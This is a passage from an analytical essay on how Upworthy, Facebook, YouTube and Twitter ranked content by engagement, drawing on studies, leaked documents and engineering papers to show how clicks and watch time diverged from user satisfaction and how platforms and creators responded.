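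Concreteness is also an imperfect measure of how much a headline withholds. The caption about the two lesbians and their baby is easy to picture, but it leaves out what the reader wants to know. A study that scored whether each headline contained the article's main fact might find a larger or smaller effect.

Upworthy's audience may have been unusual too. Everyone in the tests was already on the site, and presumably many had arrived by clicking on this sort of headline. In *The curiosity effect*, Scacco and Muddiman (2019) found the opposite preference in a field test on nine local newspaper websites, where people selected summary headlines more often. Their laboratory experiment, with 2,057 participants, suggested that this was because summaries seemed to contain more adequate information, so readers expected a clearer article and were keener to engage with it. Again the effect was small.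 Question headlines lowered anticipated engagement, measured on a five-point scale, by an estimated 0.03. The estimate for headlines with an unexplained "this" or "what happened next" was −0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Aubin Le Quéré and Matias would attribute the disagreement to where each set of headlines sat on the curve. The readers may also have differed, since someone who visits a local paper may want to know what the council decided, while someone browsing Upworthy may have no particular question until they see a headline.

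Readers may also come to recognise the trick. Robertson, who worked on another study of the archive, told PsyPost that people clicked on stories less as time went on, perhaps because the style was losing its novelty. If so, the loop would naturally slow. But the site's audience and layout also changed during those years, so the decline could have other causes.

### What Facebook did about it

Upworthy tested its headlines on its own site but reached much of its audience through Facebook. According to Matias and colleagues, people at one point shared its articles on Facebook more often than those of all mainstream American media combined. Other publishers copied its headline style, and in March 2015 Upworthy's co-founder Peter Koechley apologised, saying "we kind of broke the internet".

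By then Facebook had started to act. In *News Feed FYI* (August 2014), El-Arini and Tang defined click-bait as a headline that encourages people to click without telling them much about what they will see. They acknowledged that because such posts got a lot of clicks, Facebook showed them to more people and placed them higher in the feed. This is the company's own description of steps 3 and 4 of the loop. Yet in a Facebook survey, people preferred, 80% of the time, headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article.

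That comparison is fairly good evidence that engagement had diverged from what users wanted, and it at least suggests that withheld information was the cause. The survey asked people which headlines they preferred, not whether an article they had opened was worth their time, so the comparison doesn't quite measure satisfaction.

Facebook first tried to address the problem by measuring what people did after clicking a link, rather than by analysing the headline's wording. It took a quick return to Facebook as a sign of disappointment and a longer time away as a sign that they had found something valuable. It also compared clicks with likes and comments, since a story that many people opened but few liked or commented on might have disappointed them.

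The time people spend on an article after clicking is informative because, unlike the click, it depends on the article as well as the headline. Suppose Facebook shows two posts to 1,000 people each (the numbers are invented).

| | Clicks | Readers who come straight back | Readers who stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline that withholds the answer | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| Headline that gives the main fact | 30 | 6 | 24 |

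Ranking by clicks favours the withholding headline by two to one, but ranking by readers who stay reverses the order. A headline that arouses curiosity can still win under the new measure, as this one would have if its article had kept 50 of its 60 readers. *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?*, a paper on training people to spot clickbait, similarly distinguishes deceptive clickbait, which bears little relation to the story and disappoints the reader, from the non-deceptive kind.

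Visit length is a flawed measure of satisfaction because a reader can also leave quickly when the article answers the question at once. When Facebook announced the change, Digiday pointed out that it might hurt publishers who deliver news efficiently. If a headline asks which city will host the Olympics and the article names the city in its first line, many visits would last only five seconds. If the publisher moved the name to the eighth paragraph, visits would get longer and Facebook would count the readers as more satisfied. The measure discourages publishers from never answering, but it rewards them for delaying the answer within the article.

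In April 2016, Blank and Xu (2016) announced in *More Articles You Want to Spend Time Viewing* that Facebook's feed would also predict how long each user would spend on an article after clicking. The prediction excluded loading time and counted time only within a threshold, so that long articles would not gain an unfair advantage. The threshold should also limit the benefit of padding, because time beyond it does not count, although padding can still help an article reach it.

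Blank and Xu also noted that people want to see some stories that they don't "like" or comment on, such as serious news or a friend's sad announcement. A low ratio of likes to clicks could therefore mean that a story disappointed readers, or only that a like seemed inappropriate.

In August 2016, Peysakhovich and Hendrix wrote in *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* that Facebook's earlier change had helped, but that publishers still relied on clickbait and users still objected. Reuters reported in *Facebook's News Feed to show fewer 'clickbait' headlines* (2016) that Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, spoke of thousands of complaints a day.

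A Facebook team next examined the wording of headlines, categorising tens of thousands by whether each withheld information that readers needed to understand the article and whether it exaggerated. Facebook used these examples to build a classifier that identified phrases common in clickbait and rare in other headlines, much as a spam filter does. Facebook then demoted links from websites and Pages that consistently used such headlines.

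Babu, Liu and Zhang (May 2017) reported three refinements in *New Updates to Reduce Clickbait Headlines*. Facebook would judge individual posts as well as whole sites, cover more languages, and detect headlines that withhold information separately from those that exaggerate, since separate detection had proved more accurate. The training set had grown to hundreds of thousands of headlines. The distinction matters here because "When She Looked Under Her Couch Cushions And Saw THIS…" makes readers curious about what she saw, whereas a claim that ginger tea gives everlasting youth is false but leaves little to be curious about.

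The time measures relied on readers' behaviour to identify headlines that disappointed them. With the classifier, Facebook penalised withholding directly, so publishers could no longer escape the penalty by keeping readers on the page. But a classifier that uses only the headline can't detect whether the article delivers what the headline promises, so it will demote a teasing headline even when the story is excellent. It also learns from familiar phrases, which gives publishers a reason to find unfamiliar ones.

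Publishers and spammers adapted to Facebook's rules in at least one documented case. Fortune (2017) reported that some had begun posting still images disguised as videos, apparently because the News Feed strongly promoted video, while others put fake play buttons on pictures to get people to click through to dubious sites. Facebook responded in August 2017 by demoting both kinds of post too.

### A model of how creators respond

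Facebook's repeated corrections raise the question of what creators will make under a given ranking rule once they have had time to adjust. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, modelled this as a game. Each creator makes one item and chooses how much quality, q, and how much gaming, g, to put into it. Gaming means anything that raises engagement but makes the item worse for the user, such as a sensational headline. In their simplest version,

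Engagement = q + g

Cost to the creator = q + γg

Utility to the user = q − g/t + α

Here γ is the cost of gaming, which is always less than 1, so gaming raises engagement at a lower cost than quality does. The user's tolerance for gaming is t, and α is the value the user would get from an item with neither quality nor gaming. The platform recommends the item with the highest engagement among those the user finds at least as good as leaving. A creator earns 1 if their item is recommended.

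Immorlica and colleagues prove that if all users have the same tolerance and gaming takes some effort, the items with more gaming are also at least as high in quality, so creators don't divide into those who make good articles and those who make clickbait. Creators add gaming until the user is about to leave, and can add more only if they also raise quality. With t and α both equal to 1, an item of quality 0 can carry 1 unit of gaming and an item of quality 2 can carry 3. We should therefore expect a feed that ranks by engagement to contain good journalism under teasing headlines.

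They looked for this pattern in survey data from 1,730 Twitter users, measuring gaming by a tweet's anger and quality by its number of likes. The correlation between the two was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This evidence is not very persuasive. Likes are also a form of engagement, and people may like an angry tweet because they share the anger.

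More surprisingly, making gaming harder lowers the average quality that users consume. No creator will put in more effort than a recommendation is worth, which is 1. When gaming takes no effort, creators can put all their effort into quality, up to q = 1. If γ rises to 0.5, with t and α still at 1, the highest quality any creator will produce is only one third, because the rest of the effort goes into the gaming needed to compete. Immorlica and colleagues infer that platforms might improve quality by publishing their ranking rules, which would save creators the effort of working out how to game them.

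Facebook's classifier did not necessarily backfire. Demoting a headline reduces the reward for gaming, which is different from making gaming harder. But gaming does become harder for publishers who search for phrases the classifier will miss, and based on the model, some of this effort probably comes at the expense of their articles.

In the model, if all users are alike and α is positive, ranking by engagement leaves them worse off than recommending items at random. Suppose gaming takes creators no effort. Under engagement ranking, they add it until the user's utility is zero. Under random recommendation, they have no reason to add quality or gaming, so the user's utility is α. When users differ in tolerance, either method can be better for them. Ranking by engagement can also be worse for the platform. If there are many sufficiently different types of user, creators target narrow groups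 and invest little, and ranking by quality can then produce more engagement than ranking by engagement does.

The model assumes that users can judge an item before they consume it, which is rarely true of clickbait. Immorlica and colleagues partly avoid this problem in their example of a video site that ranks by clicks, where a user whose utility falls below zero quits the platform instead of declining to click. On that reading, the model describes users who have learned from experience what a site is like. It applies less well to the months before they learn, when a misleading headline can succeed even if the item has no quality.

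### Why people click on headlines they say they dislike

*The clickbait paradox* (Vijaykumar et al., 2026), published in *PLOS ONE*, reports an experiment that seems to contradict the idea that clickbait works. The researchers showed 203 adults mock social media posts, both true and false, with and without a clickbait style. Participants said how likely they were to like, comment on or share each post, and how truthful and credible it seemed. The clickbait style lowered both engagement and credibility. It reduced the credibility of true posts more than that of false ones, probably because people already distrusted the false ones, as Michael Craig, one of the researchers, suggested.

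Cooperativa's *Investigación concluyó que el "clickbait" ahuyenta las visitas y socava la confianza* (2026) reports that the participants were British social media users aged 18 to 35, and that 70% had been to university. The fall in engagement was concentrated among people who knew more about how news media work, while those who knew less were more likely to find clickbait posts credible, so a less educated sample might have shown a weaker effect.

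Craig called clickbait counterproductive because publishers use it to get clicks and shares, while his participants were less willing to like or comment. But the experiment measured liking, commenting and sharing, not clicks. People may open a story about what a film star looks like now without wanting their colleagues to know. Facebook relied on this gap between private curiosity and public approval when it compared clicks with likes. The clickbait posts also didn't isolate the effect of withholding the answer. Cooperativa described the style as sensationalist or emotive headlines and images, so participants may have been objecting to the exaggeration.

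Even a perfect survey could disagree with click data, because an average rating gives everyone equal weight, while a click test registers only the one or two viewers in a hundred who click. Suppose 1,000 people see a plain headline, nobody minds it, and 10 click. A teasing version shown to another 1,000 irritates 900 of them and gets 12 clicks. The teaser would win the A/B test by 20% despite doing much worse in the survey, and a publisher who saw only the clicks would not know that it had irritated 900 people.

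The setting also differs, because people rating mock posts pay attention to each one and have been asked to judge it, which probably engages what Kleinberg and colleagues called the reflective self. Someone scrolling through a feed may click before forming an opinion.

However, surveys don't always contradict clicks. *Reading dies in complexity* used *Washington Post* headlines to test whether readers prefer simple wording. In a survey experiment, 524 people chose which headlines they would read and favoured the simple versions (odds ratio 2.83), in line with the behaviour the experiment was designed to replicate. Choosing a headline to read is much closer to clicking than rating a post for credibility is.

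## YouTube: from clicks to watch time to satisfaction surveys

In 2014, Facebook began to measure how long readers stayed away after clicking a link. YouTube had replaced clicks with viewing time as its main target two years earlier. It has since decided that viewing time isn't good enough either, and now asks some viewers whether a video was worth watching.

### From views to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube's recommender favoured videos that were likely to get views, and a misleading thumbnail was enough to get a view. YouTube later illustrated the problem in *On YouTube's recommendation system* with a tennis fan who wants highlights of a Wimbledon match. The title and thumbnail of one video suggest match footage, but it shows somebody in a bedroom talking about the match. The next recommendation is another fan talking, and the viewer clicks through several more such videos before reaching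 one that shows any tennis.

This is very close to the sustained-curiosity loop. Every disappointing video got its click, so a system that counted clicks would have recorded each one as a success. The tennis fan is hypothetical, but YouTube's engineers described the same problem in real rankings. In *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, Covington and Adams (2016) wrote that ranking by click rate often promotes deceptive videos that users don't complete. Ranking by clicks therefore spread false promises that creators had made.

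YouTube changed its suggested videos in March 2012 to favour watch time, and explained why in an August post. The old system, YouTube wrote, had rewarded videos for attracting clicks rather than for keeping viewers engaged ("Cleavage thumbnails, anyone?"). The new one would favour videos that increased a viewer's total time on the site, including time spent on whatever they watched next. The company took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found. It also openly gave commercial reasons. Its viewers watched about 4 billion hours a month, but the average household watched several hours of television a day, and more viewing meant more revenue for YouTube's partners. YouTube soon applied the same principle to search results, as Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views* reported.

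YouTube said that views immediately fell by 20% and total viewing time immediately rose. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported instead that both views and total time were down, while the average view had lengthened from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. If the 20% drop and the longer views cover the same months, total viewing time would have fallen by about 7%. The two accounts may refer to different periods, but in both, people opened fewer videos and watched each for longer on average.

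Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* reported YouTube's claim that watch time had grown by 50% a year since the change. In 2012, YouTube also set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day, about seven and a half times the figure in its August post, and it reached that goal in 2016.

Watch time helps the tennis fan, who leaves the bedroom commentary after a few seconds and stays for the highlights. It would help much less if the commentator made the fan wait through nine minutes of talk to see the match point. A target of a billion hours also doesn't distinguish hours people were glad to have spent from hours they regretted. YouTube's own example is an employee who stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language.

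### How the recommender learned to predict watch time

Covington and Adams describe how YouTube built watch time into its ranking model. The model had to predict how many minutes, on average, a given user would watch a given video after being shown it. Engineers call each showing an impression, and most impressions lead to no click and therefore no viewing.

Their starting point was logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes such as clicks. An ordinary model of this kind learns the odds of a click, meaning the number of clicked impressions divided by the number of unclicked ones. YouTube gave each unclicked impression a weight of 1 and each clicked impression a weight equal to the time the user then spent watching. The model therefore learned

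Odds = (total watch time) / (N − k)

where N is the number of impressions and k is the number of clicks. If clicks are rare, N − k is almost the same as N, so the odds are close to the average watch time per impression. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* sets out to derive this result in full. The weighting made a real difference to the predictions. When Covington and Adams weighted clicked and unclicked impressions equally, their measure of mispredicted watch time got 4.1% worse.

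In an invented example, YouTube shows two videos about resetting a boiler to 1,000 people each. The first gives the answer at once. The second lasts eight minutes and gives it at the end. Of the 50 people who click on the second, 30 watch to the end and 20 give up after three minutes.

| | Answers at once | Answers at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 100 | 50 |
| Average minutes watched per click | 1 | 6 |
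| Viewers who get the answer | 90 | 30 |
| Total minutes watched | 100 | 300 |
| Odds the model learns | 100/900 = 0.11 | 300/950 = 0.32 |

The slow video scores nearly three times as high, although it gets half the clicks and helps a third as many people. The quick video would need about 240 clicks to match that score.

However, YouTube said in 2012 that it was optimising for the whole viewing session, which can change the result. If people who click on either video then watch four minutes of other videos, both produce 500 minutes. If they watch for longer, the quick video produces more, because twice as many people click on it. So the slow video's advantage depends on what people do once they have their answer. Somebody who came to YouTube for entertainment will probably keep watching, but somebody with a cold house will leave to reset the boiler.

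The system also learned which videos people watch in sequence. Its first stage, which picks candidates for ranking, was trained to predict the next video a user would watch. This worked much better than predicting a video taken at random from the user's history, partly because people usually watch episodes of a series in order. A model trained this way will naturally suggest part two to someone who has just seen part one. Most viewers would want that, but it also means that a creator who splits one answer between two videos can expect the system to recommend the second to people who have just watched the first.

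Covington and Adams wrote that they rarely obtained the "ground truth" of user satisfaction and had to model noisy behavioural signals instead. They said that choosing what to predict was more art than science. Their paper shows how watch time entered the system, but it has no data on whether slow videos gained from it. The boiler example shows the direction of the incentive, but the size of the effect on YouTube is unknown.

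### How creators respond

Given this arithmetic, an obvious strategy for creators is to make longer videos, promise something at the start and hold it back until the end. Some creators began experimenting with length almost immediately. In its August 2012 post, YouTube said it had heard from creators who were making their videos longer in the hope of more watch time, and from others who were making them shorter so that viewers would watch a larger share. The company advised against both. It pointed out that a longer video won't necessarily collect more minutes, because viewers may get bored and leave, as they do when a comedy sketch drags on.

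Measured evidence is much scarcer. Creators padding their videos could explain the longer average view in Softpedia's figures, but so could the new ranking alone, by showing more of the videos that people already watched for longer. Even a clear trend towards longer videos would be hard to interpret, since a longer video can also carry more advertising. A good test would record when each video delivers what its title promised, and compare the same channels before and after a ranking change. If the channels kept to the same subjects but delivered later in their videos, that would be fairly strong evidence that creators were responding to watch time.

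There is some evidence that tempting titles went on paying. In 2018, YouTube began to give creators data on how often people clicked when they saw a video's thumbnail. Wilson, in *Clickbait Works! The secret to getting views with the YouTube algorithm*, used this data and found that the click rate was by far the most important predictor of whether a new video got views from the recommender. This may seem to contradict the company's emphasis on watch time, but the two fit together easily, because

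Watch time per impression = (probability of a click) × (average time watched after a click)

Doubling the click rate raises this product as much as doubling the time watched. A headline that gets more clicks by withholding the answer therefore still raises the product, as long as the people it attracts stay about as long as anyone else. Wilson's result is a correlation, so it doesn't show that withholding information raised the click rate. A high click rate may also mean that YouTube is showing a good video to people who want it.

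Watch time, like Facebook's measure of time after a click, rewards creators for delaying the answer rather than withholding it entirely. Keeping viewers hopeful for ten minutes probably takes more skill than tricking them into a click and may well produce a more enjoyable video.

### Adding satisfaction to the ranking

A YouTube spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company changed its recommendation algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction". It judged satisfaction from several signals, including viewer surveys, sharing, and the "like" and "dislike" buttons. But Covington and Adams wrote in a 2016 paper that the ranking objective was generally a simple function of expected watch time. The paper may describe the system just before the change, or the change may have adjusted a ranking that still relied mostly on watch time.

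*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) described a model for the videos that YouTube suggests alongside the current one. The model predicted engagement behaviours, including clicks and time spent watching, and satisfaction behaviours, including likes, ratings and dismissals, where the user tells YouTube to remove a suggestion. These satisfaction signals reflect more than the viewer's own judgement, since people may like a video to support a friend.

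Predicting such different behaviours with one network can make the predictions worse, because features that help to predict a click may be useless for predicting a rating. The engineers therefore gave the network several small sub-networks, called experts, and let each prediction draw on its own mixture of them. In live tests on YouTube, Kumthekar and colleagues compared this design with an ordinary shared network:

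| Model | Time spent watching recommended videos | Survey ratings measure |
|---|---|---|
| Larger shared network | +0.10% | +1.89% |
| Four experts, original size | +0.20% | +1.22% |
| Eight experts, larger size | +0.45% | +3.07% |

Better prediction increased both engagement and satisfaction, so improving one doesn't always mean sacrificing the other. But the experiment changed how well the model predicted people's behaviour, and didn't test what happens when a video is good for one measure and bad for the other. In those cases the outcome depends on how the system combines its predictions. It used weighted multiplication, and the engineers tuned the weights by hand to do well on both kinds of measure. They did not publish the values.

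The boiler videos show how much the weights matter. As a simplified version of YouTube's formula, suppose that

Score = (expected watch time) × (predicted star rating)^w

The slow video has an expected watch time of 0.3 minutes per impression, against 0.1 for the quick one. If viewers would give the slow video 3 stars and the quick one 4.5, the slow video scores twice as high when w is 1. The quick video scores higher only when w is above about 2.7. In either case, a company could truthfully say that its formula includes satisfaction.

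YouTube asks viewers in surveys to rate a video from one to five stars, and then asks why if the rating is high or very low. It uses the answers to calculate what it calls valued watchtime, the time people spent on videos they gave four or five stars. Because few people fill in surveys, YouTube also trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. It keeps some real answers out of the training to check the predictions.

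Valued watchtime deals with one of the main weaknesses of watch time, since an hour that a viewer rates at two stars no longer counts as a success. But it still measures time. If all 90 people who got their answer from the quick boiler video gave it five stars, it would produce 90 valued minutes. If the 30 people who finished the slow video gave it four stars, perhaps out of relief, it would produce 240. The slow video would fall behind only if fewer than 12 of them rated it that highly. A simple average of the ratings would avoid this problem, and YouTube may use something closer to that when it ranks videos. Tubefilter (2021) reported that when Cristos Goodrow, who led work on the recommender, was asked whether total minutes or the share watched counted for more, he said it mattered which video a viewer would find more satisfying.

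A star rating also reflects both how much viewers enjoyed a video and whether they found something out, so a documentary that ends on a mystery may earn the same five stars as a clear boiler tutorial. YouTube has a more direct check for topics such as news and science, where it trains its system on the judgements of human evaluators. One question they answer is whether the content delivers on its promise.

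More recently, YouTube has replaced its hand-designed ranking formula with a learned one. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a small network that uses a form of reinforcement learning to combine the predictions in a way that maximises long-term satisfaction. In successive live tests, the network improved the company's main satisfaction measure by 0.21% and then by a further 0.66%.

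Another of their experiments shows how a recommender's measured satisfaction can include satisfaction it didn't create. The system normally estimates how much satisfaction a video adds beyond what the user would have got from YouTube anyway, for example by leaving the page and coming back later through the homepage. When the engineers removed this comparison, measured satisfaction from that page's recommendations rose by 0.2%, but satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46%. In terms of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the outside option in this comparison is another visit to YouTube, which leaves out anything the user might do elsewhere, such as spending an evening with friends.

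### Regretted videos

Outside critics of YouTube have mostly objected to harmful or false content, and much less often to withheld answers. Guillaume Chaslot, who worked on the recommender in 2010 and 2011, wrote in WIRED's *The Toxic Potential of YouTube’s Feedback Loop* that one of his main tasks had been to increase the time people spent on the site. This seemed harmless then, but nearly a decade later he thought the work had had unintended, though not unpredictable, consequences, and that in some cases the AI had gone "terribly wrong".

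In a post about its recommendations, YouTube disputes this kind of criticism without mentioning Chaslot. It says it has seen no evidence that "borderline" content, which comes close to breaking its rules, is more engaging on average than other content. Videos claiming that the Earth is flat, for instance, get far fewer views on average than those claiming it is round. When YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months.

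If that last figure is right, it is good evidence that a crude feed can be bad for business as well as for viewers. But it also means that the recommender had been promoting videos that, over ten weeks, made people watch less. YouTube had noticed this kind of content on homepages in 2015, three years after it adopted watch time. Optimising for viewing had not removed it, so people had to step in. An average across borderline videos is also a weak reply to Chaslot, because a recommender picks out the few that are likely to keep a particular person watching.

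For *YouTube Regrets* (2021), Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, offered a browser extension that let people report any YouTube video they regretted watching. Mozilla deliberately left "regret" undefined. Of the 37,380 people who installed the extension, 1,662 submitted a total of 3,362 reports between July 2020 and May 2021, according to Mozilla.

The most widely quoted result is that 71% of the reports were about videos that YouTube had recommended. This alone doesn't show that recommended videos were worse than the rest, because Mozilla also cites a YouTube executive's statement that recommendations accounted for at least 70% of viewing time. Comparing rates is more informative. Volunteers reported 13.9 of every 10,000 recommended videos they watched, and 9.6 of every 10,000 they found by searching. Some difference is to be expected, since people who search have already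 decided what they want to see, but a recommender that understood its users' wishes perfectly would presumably have done better.

Reported videos were also popular, with a median of 5,794 views a day, compared with 3,312 for the videos that volunteers had watched just before them. This fits the claim that engagement can diverge from satisfaction, but most of the people who made a video popular were not the ones who reported it, and they may have been happy with it.

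The study provides very little evidence about curiosity. Research assistants judged that about 12% of the reported videos shouldn't have been on YouTube or shouldn't have been recommended, and Mozilla's published categories, such as misinformation and violence, describe only those. The other 88% could include any number of videos that promised an answer and never gave it, or that were merely dull. The volunteers had also chosen to join a campaign against YouTube's recommendations, and reporting took some effort, so the rates don't reliably measure how often ordinary viewers feel regret.

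YouTube defends its record with a different measure, saying that recommended borderline content accounts for well under 1% of viewing and that demotions in 2019 cut American watch time on such recommendations by 70%. Neither figure covers videos that stay well within the rules but that viewers wish they hadn't watched. Mozilla also complained that YouTube hadn't published how it defines borderline content, so outsiders couldn't verify the figures.

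### What outsiders can check

YouTube's public position has changed little since then. In 2025, Todd Beaupré, who works on its recommendations, said the company was trying to understand how viewers feel as well as what they do, according to Search Engine Journal. In 2026, OutlierKit's *YouTube Satisfaction Signals*, a guide for creators, quoted a YouTube Help page that lists satisfaction surveys among the main signals, along with watch history, likes and "not interested" feedback. The guide noted that YouTube has never published how much weight each signal gets.

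Anyone can confirm that the surveys exist, because YouTube shows them to users, but the Help page doesn't show how much they affect the ranking. It would still be accurate if YouTube halved the weight on survey answers. The engineering papers are better evidence, since they describe real systems and report confidence intervals for some results. But Wu and colleagues refer readers to an earlier paper instead of defining their satisfaction measure. Their live tests also ran for only weeks, which is short for a measure of long-term satisfaction, and no outsider can repeat them.

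Mozilla has argued that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being, citing the 2019 paper by Google's engineers. I don't think the paper can settle this either way. It confirms that the ranking included clicks and watch time, but it also reports gains in survey ratings. Without the weights, readers can't tell whether engagement or satisfaction would take priority when the two conflict.

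YouTube's user controls are easier to test, because researchers can press a button and see what the site recommends next. According to its own timeline, Mozilla published a report on how much control people really have in September 2022. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) automated the process in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. They studied features such as "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" using simulated users that had first watched many videos on an assigned topic.

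Similar accounts could test whether YouTube's recommender favours videos that delay their answers. Researchers might have one group of accounts watch videos that answer at once and another watch videos on the same subjects that delay, then compare the recommendations each group gets. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand, in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube’s Recommendation Systems*, warn that drawing specific conclusions about the recommender from such audits is harder than one might expect, and that each choice of method has drawbacks. Simulated users also have no real need for an answer, so they can't show whether viewers minded the wait. For that, researchers would need real people's ratings alongside their viewing records, both of which YouTube holds.

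## Ranking by replies and reshares: Facebook in 2018 and the audit of Twitter

YouTube responded to the weaknesses of watch time by asking viewers what they thought, while Facebook responded in 2018 by favouring posts that got people talking to each other. Writing a comment takes more effort than watching a video, but it isn't necessarily better evidence that a post was worth seeing, because people also comment on posts they can't stand.

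### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

By the end of 2017, engagement on Facebook was falling. According to CNN Business' *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, which drew on internal documents, the company decided that December to rebuild its News Feed around a metric called meaningful social interactions (MSI). It launched the new ranking in early 2018.

Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'* reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wanted to draw people away from what he called passive media consumption, especially of video. Someone can watch videos for an hour without interacting with anyone, so ranking by time spent doesn't particularly favour a cousin's wedding photos. Gizmodo, which published some of the documents, says Zuckerberg presented MSI as a way to put personal connections first. The fall in engagement suggests that he also had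 a commercial motive.

*How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaked documents, lists the points a post earned for most kinds of response. The early figure for emoji reactions comes from *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a blogger's note on a press report.

| Response | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, such as "angry" | 5 from 2017, 0 to 2 by September 2020 |
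| Reshare | 5 in January 2018 |
| Text comment | 15 to 30 in January 2018, depending on length |

The formula also took into account the relationship between the people involved, such as a post's author and a commenter. According to Nieman Lab (2021), reactions counted for more than likes because Facebook thought they showed that a post had made a greater emotional impression. They may well show this, but the impression could be negative.

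Facebook had some evidence for its weights. The American broadcaster KEYT reported that the company surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who was interacting with them than about whether the interaction was a comment or a share. But they were describing the comments they got before the change. Once comments earned up to 30 points each, publishers had a reason to attract them from anyone, whatever the commenter's mood.

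Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about this in 2018. The Wall Street Journal (2021) quoted his email about a BuzzFeed post on things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. The post got 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people who were criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. He said BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals struggled to reach people. If we apply the points above to the raw totals, the shares were worth 65,000 and the comments at least 240,000, so a post that people only liked would have needed at least 305,000 likes to match it. Peretti was hardly a neutral witness, since his business depended on viral posts, but he was complaining that Facebook rewarded the wrong ones.

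Facebook's own researchers had similar worries. The change had worked to some extent, as interactions began to pick up, but data scientists wrote in a memo that it had "unhealthy side effects" on public content such as politics and news, and that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares". In April 2019 an employee wrote on an internal message board about political figures weaponising angry reactions, according to Canal Meio. Facebook later cut the value of an angry reaction to zero, apparently with no effect on engagement. If so, rewarding anger for years had done little to increase engagement.

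A Facebook spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had tested several versions of MSI before launch and kept refining the formula in response to research and user feedback. The News Media Alliance, a publishers' lobby, reported that another spokesman, Andy Stone, said the world's divisions had been growing for decades and ranking changes were not to blame for them. Stone may be right, but the claim in the memos was narrower and concerned which posts people were resharing. The memos also contain little about satisfaction. A feed can contain more toxic posts without its readers thinking their time badly spent, so finding out whether they are satisfied requires asking them.

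### The audit of Twitter

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed Twitter users for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American adults through a website for paid online work. Participants had to use Twitter at least a few times a week and follow at least 50 accounts.

A browser extension copied the first ten tweets from each participant's usual timeline, which Twitter ranked by predicted engagement, and covered the screen so that the participant couldn't read the tweets yet. At the same time, the researchers retrieved the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. This chronological timeline shows what people get from their choice of whom to follow, without any added ranking.

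Participants then saw all the tweets from both timelines, mixed together in random order. They rated how angry, anxious, happy and sad each tweet's author seemed, and how strongly they felt each of those emotions themselves. If they considered a tweet political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it expressed hostility towards the other side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about people on the left and the right. Finally, they answered "yes", "indifferent" or "no" when asked whether they wanted to see tweets like each tweet on Twitter.

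Some people took part in more than one of the study's four rounds, which produced 1,730 complete sets of answers. The researchers calculated each effect as

Effect = (engagement average − chronological average) / (standard deviation in the chronological timelines)

An effect of 0.5 therefore means that ranking shifted the average by half of the usual variation between people's chronological timelines.

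| | Chronological | Ranked by engagement | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger, 0 to 4 | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 |
| Reader's anger, 0 to 4 | 0.31 | 0.41 | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness, 0 to 4 | 0.94 | 1.03 | +0.12 |
| Author's anger, political tweets only | 1.13 | 1.44 | +0.75 |
| Share of tweets hostile to the other side | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |
| Feeling about the other side, −2 to 2 | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
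| Wants such tweets, −1 to 1 | 0.507 | 0.526 | +0.06 |
| Wants such tweets, political tweets only | 0.519 | 0.465 | −0.18 |

All of these effects were statistically significant. Anger rose most, and the share of political tweets expressing at least some anger went from 52% to 62%. Readers felt more of all four emotions with the ranked timeline. Milli and colleagues had predicted that readers would feel happier and less angry, because companies test their rankings for retention and people presumably return to things that cheer them up.

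The results on satisfaction are more mixed, as ranking raised it slightly overall but lowered it for political tweets. Participants said they wanted 65% of the ranked tweets and 63% of the chronological ones. Among political tweets, they didn't want 22% of the ranked ones, compared with 16% of the chronological ones. Yet Twitter's own A/B tests had found that ranking by engagement makes people spend more time on the site.

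One weakness of the audit is that wanting more tweets like this one is not quite the same as finding the time well spent. A reader may be glad to have seen sad news and still not want more of it. Participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey.

The ranked timelines also showed older tweets, with a median age of 15 hours, compared with an hour and a half in the chronological ones. In the ranked timelines, 57% of tweets came from accounts the participants followed, compared with 69% in the chronological ones. Elon Musk's tweets appeared 1,387 times in the ranked timelines and 151 times in the chronological ones. The newsletter Platformer alleged at the time that Twitter was deliberately boosting the tweets of Musk, its owner, which he denied. If the allegation was right, part of the difference between the timelines came from his instructions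 rather than from what the system had learned.

A separate study, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023), compared people's timelines with the accounts they subscribed to and also found that Twitter amplified emotional and toxic tweets. But Milli and colleagues point out that amplification alone can't show that a ranking works against its users, who may want the most emotional posts from the accounts they follow.

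### Re-ranking the tweets by stated preference

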